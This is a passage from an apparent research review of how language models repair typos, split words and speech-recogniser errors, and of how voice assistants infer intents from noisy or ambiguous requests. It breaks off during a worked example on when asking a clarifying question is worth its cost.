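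Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that when a word is split into pieces, the model's internal vector for the last piece comes to represent the whole word. They split single-token words, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to Meta's Llama 2 7B. At each layer, they checked which word in the vocabulary was closest to the last piece's vector. By the middle layers, the closest word was the original in more than 80% of cases. For words with typos (two letters swapped, one deleted or one added), the figure was about 40%. The correct word is often present in the model's internal state, but this measurement alone doesn't show that later layers use it.

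Activation patching can show cause and effect by copying part of a model's internal state from a run on one input into a run on another and observing what changes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used this method on pairs of split words. Llama 2 rejoined "po" and "or" into "poor", but failed to rejoin "err" and "or" into "error". The last piece is the same in both, so the difference must come from the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, in the second layer only, the final vector moved much closer to the one for "poor". Over thousands of such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap on average.

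Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "folder" and "food", which both began with "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The same pattern appeared in twelve models, in the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

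All the words in this experiment were spelled correctly. The results explain how a model can turn "y" and "oung" into "young", but to turn "you" and "neg" into "young", the model also has to ignore the extra "e".

### Typo neurons and typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to misspelling itself. They asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most to the answer. To rule out neurons that respond to any split word, they also made a version that kept the correct spelling but split the word into as many tokens as the typo, such as "y" and "oung".

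Each neuron received the score

Δ = s(typo) − max[s(clean), s(split)]

where s is its average activation on one version of the text. Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. They then set the output of these neurons to zero and repeated the task, an experiment known as ablation. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. The table shows the accuracy of three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google.

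| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definitions | Definitions with one typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 100% | 86% |
| | random | 98% | 87% |
| | typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 100% | 93% |
| | random | 99% | 96% |
| | typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | none | 100% | 95% |
| | random | 98% | 94% |
| | typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

Typo neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they aren't dedicated to typos. In the smallest model, switching them off lowered scores by 13 points on definitions with a typo and 16 points on clean ones. The drop was also larger on clean definitions in five of the other nine models that Tsuji and colleagues tested. It was larger on definitions with a typo in only three, all from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The neurons probably process grammar and word structure in general, and misspelled words probably require more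 of that processing.

Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the first fifth of its layers, while the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had many in the last fifth. All the models had many in between. Earlier research suggests that early layers assemble tokens into words, middle layers relate words to the wider context, and late layers prepare the next token. Tsuji and colleagues infer that either the early or the late layers can fix a typo using neighboring tokens, and that the middle layers are central to correcting typos because they use the wider context.

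The ablation doesn't test this account, because it switched off typo neurons in all layers at once. Some support comes from comparing 100 definitions that Gemma 2 still answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. When the answer was correct, more of the typo neurons were in the layers between 20% and 40% of the way through the model. In the two larger models, more were in the earliest layers when the answer was wrong. These are correlations, and Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

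The evidence for specialized attention heads is weaker. The heads that responded most to typos spread their attention over more of the text, which could mean they were gathering context. But on definitions with a typo, switching off these "typo heads" in the largest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy from 95% to 67%, while switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 33%. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a single important head in the random group could have caused this difference. Typo heads mattered more than random ones in the smallest Gemma 2 model and the two smallest Qwen 2.5 models. The comparison shows little in the Llama 3 models and the two largest Qwen 2.5 models, where switching off either group left accuracy below 20%.

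### Letters or context?

Other experiments suggest that context contributes little to recognizing a misspelled word. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of long words, such as "relatinioshp" for "relationship", and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. They then measured how similar the scrambled word's vector was to the original's in three Llama models. With a quarter of the inner letters scrambled, the vectors were almost identical by the last layer, but with all of them scrambled, the similarity was only about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is identical. Removing the context barely changed the similarity. Kaplan and colleagues likewise found that split words were only slightly harder to recover without the preceding text.

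Despite these results, context may still play a role in the middle layers. The scrambled words had at least ten letters and kept their first and last ones, so the letters alone usually identified the word. Context matters more for short typos that fit several words, such as "acress". Llama models also process text from left to right, so the vector for a word can't reflect the words after it. A model that corrects a transcript writes its answer after receiving the whole text, so it can use the words on both sides of an error.

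In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) traced the effect of errors through the layers. They misspelled or replaced words in questions, then copied vectors from a run on the clean question into the run on the damaged one. In early layers, restoring the vectors at the damaged words had the largest effect on the answer. In later layers, restoring them had little effect, and the vectors at undamaged words mattered more, especially the one at the last position, where the model produces its answer. By then, the error has either affected the rest of the sentence or stopped mattering. This method shows where an error can still affect the answer, but it does not isolate the step that makes the repair, because the copied vectors contain information from the clean question that a model in ordinary use would not have.

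The same pattern appeared in a small model that Garg and Beck had trained only on correct number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. It could often continue a sequence correctly even after they damaged the sequence by replacing some of the numbers. A model can therefore learn to tolerate errors just by learning the regularities of clean data. The repair also did not depend on a few specialized heads, since accuracy stayed close to normal, on average across layers, when they switched off all eight heads in a single layer. Before any training on damaged sequences, the model's accuracy fell to half when 40% of the numbers were damaged. Further training on moderately damaged sequences raised that threshold to 90%.

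Early layers also contain signs that a repair will fail. For the larger language models, Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on the first layer's output to predict which damaged questions the model would get wrong. The 10% of inputs it rated riskiest contained 2.6 times as many failures as a random 10%. This is a correlation, but a system could use it to decide when to ask the user for clarification.

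### Explicit and implicit denoising

A model can also correct a text by writing out a clean version before using it. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) studied this with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers inserted an invisible character after every visible one, as a possible way to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot. The word "the" then reaches the model as six tokens, three for the letters and three for the invisible characters.

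Splitting words into letters did little harm to the accuracy of large models. When Zhuo and colleagues made each character a separate token without adding noise, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6% to 88.3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Small models lost more accuracy, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9% to 24.0%. Adding noise did much more damage. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B fell from 94.1% to 43.4% with its reasoning mode off. An instruction to remove the meaningless characters raised this to 66.0%, and one worked example of a problem rewritten without noise raised it to 78.8%.

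Zhuo and colleagues sorted Qwen3-30B's answers by whether the model had written out a clean version of the problem.

| Model's response | Share of answers, no help | Correct, no help | Share of answers, one example | Correct, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate rewrite | 22.4% | 93% | 87.5% | 85% |
| Rewrite with errors | 44.9% | 28% | 12.4% | 40% |
| No rewrite | 32.7% | 33% | 0.1% | 0% |

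A problem that is easy to read is also easier to solve, so the high success rate after an accurate rewrite doesn't prove that rewriting helped. The prompting experiment is better evidence, because adding the example caused many more accurate rewrites and a much higher score. But the example also showed the model what the noise looked like, so rewriting may not account for the whole gain.

The model also solved a third of the problems that it did not rewrite, so some of the correction must happen inside it. Zhuo and colleagues call this implicit denoising. The model wrote "the" as a whole token, even when the worked example was split into single letters. They had expected it to follow a simple rule, skipping each noise character and copying the next letter. Accuracy also depended on length, although such a rule should work as well at the end of a long text as at the beginning. When they put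 a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem and added noise to both, accuracy fell from 43.4% to 5.2%. Without noise, the introduction made almost no difference.

This evidence makes strict copying unlikely, but it doesn't show what the model does instead. Models normally write common words as single tokens, so the whole-word output is weak evidence about the steps before it. Accuracy was also higher when the noise was regular. It was 43.4% when exactly one invisible character followed each letter, but 25.8% when the number varied randomly between zero and two. Some attention heads focused mainly on the real letters, but Zhuo and colleagues didn't switch them off to see whether they mattered.

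The type of noise also affected accuracy. Accuracy fell to 3.2% when each character was followed by a visible "A" instead of an invisible character, lower than with two A's. The tokenizer had merged many of the A's with neighboring letters, which gave the model misleading tokens. The anomaly disappeared when Zhuo and colleagues forced every character into its own token. A wrong token can therefore be harder to correct than a string of fragments.

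A later version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, adds tests with many typos and with shuffled letters. It reports that many models still perform well on text that people can hardly read.

### From typos to misheard words

The findings on split words apply most directly to recognisers that spell letter by letter, such as Apple's, which wrote "baised" for "raised". When a recogniser mishears "heat" as "feet", there are no pieces to rejoin and no odd spelling to reveal the mistake, but knowing that the two words sound alike helps to correct it. Garg and Beck's experiments with replaced words are closer to ordinary recogniser errors, but their replacements were function words, such as "the" or "of", which seldom sound like the words they replaced.

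Models trained only on text have some knowledge of how words sound. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the speech sounds (phonemes) in a word from a model's vectors. The probe was right for about 96% of single-token words when given the token vectors of Llama 3.2 1B, and for 42% when given random vectors. The model presumably learned about sounds from text such as rhymes, spelling patterns and pronunciation guides.

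A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether Llama does, McLaughlin and colleagues took the vector of the target word in a prompt that asked for rhymes, subtracted the direction for its vowel and added the direction for another. As they strengthened the change, Llama tended to switch to words with the new vowel. For "leet", the rhymes moved from the vowel of "feet" to that of "bet". Patching also identified one attention head, about three quarters of the way through the model, that had more than twice the effect of any other component on the choice of rhyme. These interventions show that Llama uses information about sound to find rhymes. Neither these interventions nor the typo experiments were done on a model while it corrected a speech transcript, so whether correctors use the same mechanism is still unknown.

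#### Tokens and syllables

Tokenizers split words without regard to pronunciation, which can make it harder for a model to represent how words sound. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme, using rhymes with different spellings, such as "night" and "kite". On vectors from the layer a fifth of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Putting slashes between the letters, which forces the tokenizer to separate them, raised this to 85.1%. But when Liao and Shi asked models directly whether words rhymed, the slashes did not reliably help.

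Liao and Shi also compared words whose tokens match their syllables with words whose tokens don't. "Musical" has the syllables "mu", "si" and "cal", but a tokenizer might split it into "mus" and "ical". In most models, probes predicted pronunciation and the number of syllables better for the matching words. They describe most of their analyses as correlational because the two groups also differ in other ways. For example, the mismatched words more often had related words in other languages.

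#### Knowing a sound and finding the word

Knowledge of sound is easier to test separately from knowledge of spelling in Chinese than in English, because Chinese characters that sound identical can look completely different. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested models on 1,684 sentences with puns in which one word stands in for another that sounds the same. The model had to find the pun and name the intended word. A corrector faces a similar problem when a word in a transcript does not fit its sentence.

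In a second task, the models had to restore common four-character idioms after a program replaced the characters with others that sound the same. Yue and colleagues also tested this in two steps. They asked first for the pronunciation in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and then for the idiom from its pinyin. The last column of the table shows the product of the success rates for these two steps.

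| Model | Pun found | Intended word recovered | Idiom restored directly | Idiom restored through pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90.0% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.5% | 53.0% | 35.1% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 71.2% | 61.8% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.0% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.0% | 81.3% | 97.7% | 100% |

Every model found at least 90% of the puns, but the share of intended words they recovered ranged from 15% to 81%. Native speakers scored close to 100% on both parts. The models could detect from the meaning that a word was out of place, but were much worse at using its sound to find the right one. In noisy-channel terms, they had a good prior but made poor use of information about the channel.

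Most of the models had the knowledge they needed to restore the idioms. GPT-4o restored 61.8% of the idioms directly, although it could write the pinyin for 99.6% of them and name 94.6% from pinyin. Yue and colleagues conclude that models don't directly connect words that sound alike, and do better when they write out the pronunciation first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before answering, often did this without being told to. Fang and colleagues' correction procedure, which also made the model write out pronunciations, may have worked partly for the same reason.

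*Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) reports a similar gap between having information and using it. Most Mandarin syllables have an initial consonant, a final part and a tone, and changing only the tone can produce a different word. Models had to choose which of two characters sounded the same as a third. When the wrong choice differed in all three features, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 98.4% of the time. When it differed only in tone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 72.7% and the Qwen2.5 text models scored between 51% and 56%, close to chance.

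Yet a probe could identify the tone quite well from the character's vector alone. Ji and colleagues altered the vectors inside Qwen2.5 7B to push its answers toward characters with a different initial, final or tone. This worked well for initials and finals but only weakly for tones. The model therefore encodes tone, but tone has little influence on what it writes. So a text-only corrector may have particular trouble when a Mandarin recogniser writes a character with the right syllable but the wrong tone.

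Training can help a model use its knowledge of how words sound. Liao and Shi fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 general conversations, some with added phonetic spellings, and 1,200 exercises on rhymes, syllables and pronunciation. The model improved on all three skills, but its scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by about one percentage point.

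## Can a model find the right intent in a wrong transcript?

A voice assistant can often act correctly on an imperfect transcript because it needs only the intent (the action the speaker wants) and the slots (the details of that action). Many sentences express the same intent, so a language model may identify it without correcting the transcript. In experiments so far, success has depended more on which words the recogniser got wrong than on how capable the language model was.

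### Which errors are harmless?

In *SLURP* (2020), Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues released 72,277 recordings of commands to a home assistant, and many later studies have used them. For "Make a calendar entry for brunch on Saturday morning with Aaronson", the intent is to create a calendar entry, and the slots are the event, date, time of day and person. The collection has 17,181 different sentences but fewer than 80 intents. Bastianelli and colleagues ran two recognisers on the recordings, and for nearly 60% of the recordings at least one recogniser produced a perfect transcript. Including transcripts that had errors but got every slot value right raised the share to about 73%.

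A moderate word error rate (WER) may hardly affect how often a model finds the right intent. For *Speech-MASSIVE* (Lee, Calapodescu and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of 12 languages recorded professionally translated commands from SLURP. Whisper transcribed the Spanish, Russian and German test recordings with WERs between 9% and 12%, and some of the errors were only numbers written as digits. A small text model, fine-tuned on correct text, was less than two percentage points less accurate at finding the intent from these transcripts than from the correct text. The gap was larger in languages that Whisper transcribed less accurately, such as Arabic, where the WER was 34%.

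*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) tested voice agents, which are language models that carry out spoken requests by calling other programs. It sorted recogniser errors by the role of the misheard word in the request. The table shows how often each kind of error came before a wrong action.

| Misheard word | Transcripts with such an error | Followed by a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 42 | 48% |
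| Number | 104 | 34% |
| Name or other entity | 128 | 29% |
| Word that signals the intent | 87 | 26% |
| Other slot value | 159 | 18% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 201 | 9% |
| Other non-critical word | 236 | 7% |

A transcript with several errors can appear in more than one row, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each error. But the pattern was similar when the researchers substituted words by a fixed rule. Replacing words that mattered to the task lowered scores by an average of 16.8 points, compared with 2.0 points for other words. Errors in negations are probably so damaging because a command still makes sense without the negation but means the opposite.

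#### Intents and slots

Transcription errors affect slots more than intents, because the rest of a sentence often gives no clue to a name or a time. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) on the correct text of SLURP commands. They then gave the models Whisper's transcripts of the recordings, with and without babble noise (a mixture of other people's voices).

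| Input | Intents right, 3B | Intents right, 7B | Slot F1, 3B | Slot F1, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 89.9% | 91.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Transcript of clean speech | 81.3% | 82.0% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Noise at 10 dB | 67.2% | 68.0% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Noise at 0 dB | 26.2% | 26.1% | 20.4% | 20.7% |

On clean speech, the 7B model lost about a tenth of its score on intents and more than a quarter of its score on slots. Some of the slots it lost were nearly right. Bastianelli and colleagues pointed out that strict scoring rejects "pizzas" for "pizza" and proposed a measure that gives partial credit. On that measure, the 7B model's score fell from 86.0% to 70.2%, still a larger drop than for intents.

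In one test recording, the speaker said "heat down" and Whisper transcribed it as "Feet down." The smaller Qwen model returned the action "deactivate" and the object "feet". A program that had to choose from a list of devices in the house could not have returned "feet". A model that received the audio instead of the transcript answered correctly. In another recording, "is it going to rain on monday" became "Is it going straight on Monday?", which the model interpreted as a question about transport. A person might have guessed "to rain" from the sound of "straight" and from what people usually ask a home assistant.

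Slots can remain wrong even when a system checks them with the speaker. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), voice agents from the GPT, Gemini and Grok families collected details from callers and at first got 42% to 69% of those details wrong. The agents could read a detail back or ask the caller to spell it, but only 24% to 37% of the wrong details they checked ended up correct. Agents often repeated the error or invented a replacement.

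#### Errors in longer conversations

Names also matter most in some longer tasks. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) used a speech synthesizer to read transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases aloud. They added echo and office noise, transcribed the audio with a small Whisper model, and gave the results to four language models. Meeting summaries did not become significantly worse until the WER reached about 20%, although this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across models.

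Shapira and colleagues then used the correct transcripts to repair one kind of word at a time. When the models answered questions about a conversation, repairing names helped all four the most for the amount of text changed. Repairing verbs or adverbs usually helped much less. The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. Repairing only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the worst transcripts lowered their WER from about 90% to about 40%, and GPT-4o-mini summarized them much better than unrepaired transcripts with the same WER.

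### Intent detection in noise

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared how well two programs find intents as noise increases. They took 120 requests from CLINC150, a public collection with 150 intents, had a synthetic voice read them, added white noise, and transcribed the audio with a small Whisper model. One program was Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, which received a list of possible intents but no examples. The other was a simple classifier that had learned from 15,250 labeled requests which words and word pairs go with each intent. It used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rarer ones more weight.

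| Noise level | Claude Haiku | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| 20 dB | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| 10 dB | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| 5 dB | 95.8% | 88.3% |
| 0 dB | 92.5% | 80.0% |

At 0 dB, the transcripts had an average WER of 28.9%. Claude got seven more requests wrong than it did without noise, and the word-count classifier got 15 more wrong. A misheard word doesn't help a program that counts words, but a language model can interpret it using its resemblance to the right word and the rest of the sentence. That would explain why Claude made fewer additional errors, but the difference of eight requests could also be partly due to chance.

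The white noise was also easier to deal with than its decibel level suggests. At the same 0 dB, Choi and colleagues' models found only 26% of the intents. Their test used real speakers, some of them far from the microphone, and background babble, which, unlike white noise, contains words that a recogniser can mistake for the user's.

Rodrigues and Vas left their best conventional classifier out of the noise test. That classifier was RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they had fine-tuned on labeled requests. The test therefore shows Claude's advantage over counting words, but not whether Claude handles recogniser errors better than a fine-tuned model does.

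On correct text, RoBERTa was at least as good as Claude. It found the right intent for 95.9% of the queries in ATIS, a collection of questions about air travel, compared with 84.1% for Claude and 95.2% for the word-count classifier. On CLINC150, RoBERTa scored 89.1% and Claude 88.5%, a statistical tie. RoBERTa took about 2 milliseconds per request, while Claude took about a second. But RoBERTa can only output intents it was trained on. When Rodrigues and Vas trained it on half of CLINC150's intents and tested it on the other half, it scored zero, while Claude scored 93.9% when given the list of new intents.

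Part of Claude's deficit on ATIS came from labeling conventions. ATIS includes combined labels such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often chose plausible combinations that were not on the list. In *Can ChatGPT Detect Intent?*, He and Garner (2023) found a similar problem in SLURP. They examined 100 of ChatGPT's errors on correct transcripts and judged that 79 were not strictly errors. For example, SLURP labels "Please tell me news related to the stock market" as a question about stocks, but ChatGPT classified it as a request for news. Other commands were themselves ambiguous.

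#### Rejecting a request

When a transcript is too damaged to interpret, an assistant should reject it instead of guessing. CLINC150 doesn't test this directly, but it includes 1,000 out-of-scope requests, which match none of the 150 intents. Claude rejected 85.6% of them, RoBERTa 58.1%, and the word-count classifier 36.4%.

The published scores imply that Claude also rejected more valid requests, about 160 of 4,500 compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Counting all errors, Claude got 89.2% of the valid requests right and RoBERTa 96.0%. Claude's caution would suit an assistant that can unlock doors better than one that plays music. The requests had no transcription errors, so Claude might still accept a garbled transcript that resembles a valid command.

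### Cleaning the recording

Many voice systems filter a recording to remove noise before the recogniser receives it. Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, tested whether this helps a language model find the intent. They took 2,974 SLURP recordings, transcribed them with Whisper, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, choose one of 77 intents for each. They then altered the recordings, repeated the process, and calculated the output divergence rate (ODR):

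ODR = recordings with a different predicted intent / all recordings

A changed prediction isn't necessarily a worse one, so Fela and Mowlaee also used SLURP's labels to sort the changes.

| Recording | ODR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at 10 dB | 13.5% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Noise, then a noise filter | 31.8% | 18.9% | 2.5% | 10.4% |
| Reverberation, then a filter | 10.8% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
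| Echo of another speaker | 83.6% | 58.4% | 2.5% | 22.7% |
| Echo, then an echo canceller | 40.4% | 24.0% | 2.4% | 14.0% |

Noise changed 13.5% of the intents but lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points. The noise filter, MetricGAN+, made things much worse, with a drop of 16.4 points. Its developers trained it to raise PESQ, a score that estimates how good speech sounds to people. It raised the average PESQ from 1.76 to 1.94, on a scale that goes up to 4.5, but it also removed parts of the speech that Whisper needed.

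Whisper often produced fluent sentences from the filtered audio, so the errors were hard to detect from the text. "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go", and "What is the capital of Kazakhstan?" became "This is a caption for Justin." Of the 562 recordings that went from right to wrong, 48.4% were assigned one of two catch-all intents, one for greetings and one for odd remarks. Gemini had to choose an intent from the list and could not report that a transcript made no sense, so a catch-all may have been the most reasonable choice. An assistant could respond to a catch-all intent by asking the user to repeat the command, which would be safer than carrying out the wrong one.

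In the echo test, a loudspeaker in the room played another person's voice at least as loudly as the user spoke, as can happen on a conference call. Whisper usually transcribed the other person. The transcript could be accurate and fluent but contain nothing the user had said, so no language model could have recovered the user's intent from it. The echo canceller, which removes the loudspeaker's sound from the recording, roughly halved the number of changed intents.

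#### An inflated error rate

The WERs in this study are misleading. Fela and Mowlaee report 50.7% for Whisper on the clean recordings, while He and Garner measured 16.7% with Whisper on the same collection. Fela and Mowlaee attribute their figure to the difficulty of spontaneous speech, but SLURP's speakers read their commands from a tablet.

The likely cause is formatting. SLURP's reference transcripts have no capital letters or punctuation, Whisper adds both, and Fela and Mowlaee don't mention removing them before scoring. Comparing "I would like to hear some rap music." with "i would like to hear some rap music" word for word would give two errors in eight words, a WER of 25% for a perfect transcript. A second recogniser in the study, wav2vec2, writes no punctuation and had a lower WER on clean speech (38.8%), but noise changed far more of the intents predicted from its transcripts (35.2%)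 than from Whisper's.

This problem doesn't affect the ODR, which compares intents rather than words. But it does weaken Fela and Mowlaee's conclusion that the language model tolerates many transcription errors. They based this on the ODR always being lower than the WER, but much of the WER was already present on clean speech, where the ODR is zero by definition. Noise raised Whisper's WER by only 2.4 points while changing 13.5% of the intents.

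### Tidying the transcript

Tidying a transcript can also remove information even when every word is correct. "You turned the heat down?" and "You turned the heat down." differ only in punctuation, but the first is a question and the second is a statement. An utterance's dialogue act is its function in the conversation, such as asking, agreeing or showing that one is listening.

Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, tested how tidying transcripts of telephone conversations, meetings and call-center dialogues affects programs that identify dialogue acts. The heaviest tidying removed capital letters, punctuation and fillers such as "um", and wrote out informal words in full. It lowered the average scores of all five neural models on all three collections. On meetings, RoBERTa's average F1, with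 every dialogue act counted equally, fell from 0.593 to 0.550 when fillers were removed and to 0.485 with the heaviest tidying.

The effect of removing fillers depended on which words were removed and the kind of conversation. On meetings, removing only "um", "uh" and "erm" lowered the scores of all six programs tested. On call-center dialogues, nearly all the harm came from a longer list that included "mhm" and "uh-huh", which can be a listener's entire reply. On telephone calls, removing fillers slightly improved some models.

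Function words rarely affect a command, but they can matter for other kinds of intent. Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models could identify dialogue acts, such as asking, agreeing or hesitating. Repairing function words and other minor words was the only kind of repair that helped all four language models. The evidence is weak because the models did poorly on this task even with correct transcripts, but it suggests that a corrector should keep the original wording if another program will use the transcript to identify dialogue acts.

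### Does a stronger model absorb more errors?

Stronger language models usually give better answers from faulty transcripts, but they also give better answers from correct ones. To find out whether they tolerate errors better, an experimenter has to compare how much worse each model's answers get when the transcript is faulty instead of correct.

Jung and Choi (2026) did this in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, using 1,500 questions about short Korean texts. A synthetic voice read the questions, and Whisper transcribed them at different noise levels. Four language models then received each transcribed question with the correct text of the passage containing the answer. The table shows the F1 score, which measures how much each answer overlaps with the correct one.

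| Model | Correct question | Noise at 0 dB | Noise at −10 dB | Share of score kept at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.819 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.849 | 0.799 | 0.580 | 68% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 0.870 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 67% |

At 0 dB, all four models kept 93% or 94% of their original score. At −10 dB, where Whisper got about half the characters wrong, the weakest model kept the largest share of its score. EXAONE still gave the best answers, but only because it started with the highest score. Jung and Choi conclude that the main limit was the information lost in transcription.

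A single wrong character could change the question. Many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable units, each with its own meaning and written as one character. In one example from the study, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the "first dynasty". On 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, the smaller Qwen model had an F1 score of only 0.647.

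Other comparisons also show little or no advantage for stronger models. Adding noise hurt Choi and colleagues' 7B model as much as their 3B model. Fela and Mowlaee repeated part of their test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is much more capable than Flash Lite. Noise changed 15.4% of Pro's intents, compared with 13.5% of Flash Lite's. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini was the best model on accurate transcripts, but Llama 3.1 8B did better than it on very faulty ones, in both summarizing and answering questions.

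Telling a model to expect errors has not helped much either. Jung and Choi told models in the prompt that the question might contain transcription errors and asked them to infer the original meaning. This made almost no difference to the two largest models and lowered SOLAR's average score from 0.606 to 0.569. He and Garner also warned ChatGPT about errors, but its accuracy on SLURP intents still fell from 83.9% with correct text to 74.0% with Whisper's transcripts. GPT-3.5 did slightly better when He and Garner told it to correct the transcript before choosing an intent. Its accuracy was 67.2% with five examples in the prompt, compared with 64.8% when it chose directly with ten examples.

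Training a model on the task can matter more than its size. *Contrastive and Consistency Learning for Neural Noisy-Channel Model in Spoken Language Understanding* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned model with 110 million parameters found intents in SLURP transcripts more accurately than larger language models did. GPT-4 recognized a request for an alarm despite minor errors in the transcript but had trouble when the errors were severe.

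A stronger model can help only when a weaker one cannot resolve an error and the transcript still contains enough evidence to resolve it. "Is it going straight on Monday?" probably contains such an error. Models have become better at using the sound of words. He and Garner asked ChatGPT to identify 50 well-known places from their Chinese names spelled in Latin letters, and it got only 10% right, while GPT-4 later got all of them. The strongest models of December 2026 may therefore recover more intents than the models in these experiments did. But even the best model would find very little evidence in "This is a caption for Justin" that the speaker meant the capital of Kazakhstan.

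## What can a model do when the request itself is ambiguous?

Even when a recogniser transcribes "set an alarm for seven" perfectly, the assistant can't tell whether the user means the morning or the evening. The request is incomplete, and a better recogniser would not help because the user never said which. The request "turn the feet down" is corrupted instead, because the recogniser transcribed "heat" as "feet", and the recording may still show what the user said.

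The information limit on correctors applies in both cases, but an incomplete request leaves some uncertainty about the intent even when the transcript has no errors. The model has to rely on the information it already has about alarms and this user, or get more.

### What can be wrong with a request?

Some requests contain a word or name with more than one meaning. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which could ask for a literal translation or for a cultural symbol. Other requests leave out a detail, such as the year in "Who was the president?"

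A request can also rest on a false premise. Cerdido is one of the municipalities of Ortegal, a district in Spain. Someone who asks for "the other two" assumes there are three in total, but there are four. Even a clear, complete request with no false statements may not serve the user's goal. Someone in a cold room may set the thermostat to 30 °C to warm the room faster, but a simple on-off heater heats it at the same rate whether the target is 20 or 30.

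A model can ask the user to clarify a double meaning or supply a missing detail. Asking is less useful when the request rests on a false belief. A user who thinks Ortegal has three municipalities will probably say so again, so the model has to point out the mistake. None of the benchmarks below tests requests that are clear but don't serve the user's goal. A model could recognize such requests only if it knew the goal.

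### Guess, offer several readings, or ask

A model that guesses combines its prior with the context. Most people who ask for an alarm at seven probably mean the morning, but someone who asks at 6:40 p.m., just after starting the oven, probably means the evening.

Offering several readings works well for questions of fact. If a user asks who played Annie, the model can name the actresses in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. This approach works less well for actions, since the model can't turn a heater both on and off. It also requires the model to have learned about the other readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) illustrates this with the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" A model that has learned the cast of only one version can't offer alternatives and may not detect the ambiguity.

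The remaining option is to ask, which gives the best information but takes the user's time.

### When is a question worth its cost?

Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. The expected loss from guessing is (1 − p)L, so the model should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a wrong alarm causes the user 10 units of lost time and annoyance, and a question causes 1. If the model assigns an 80% probability that the user means the morning, the expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.5, so it should set the alarm. The table adds a case in which the user has a flight to catch and a wrong alarm causes a loss of 100.

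| Confidence in the best guess | Expected loss, ordinary day | Expected loss, day of a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 (ask) | 20 (ask) |
| 90% | 1 (either) | 10 (ask) |
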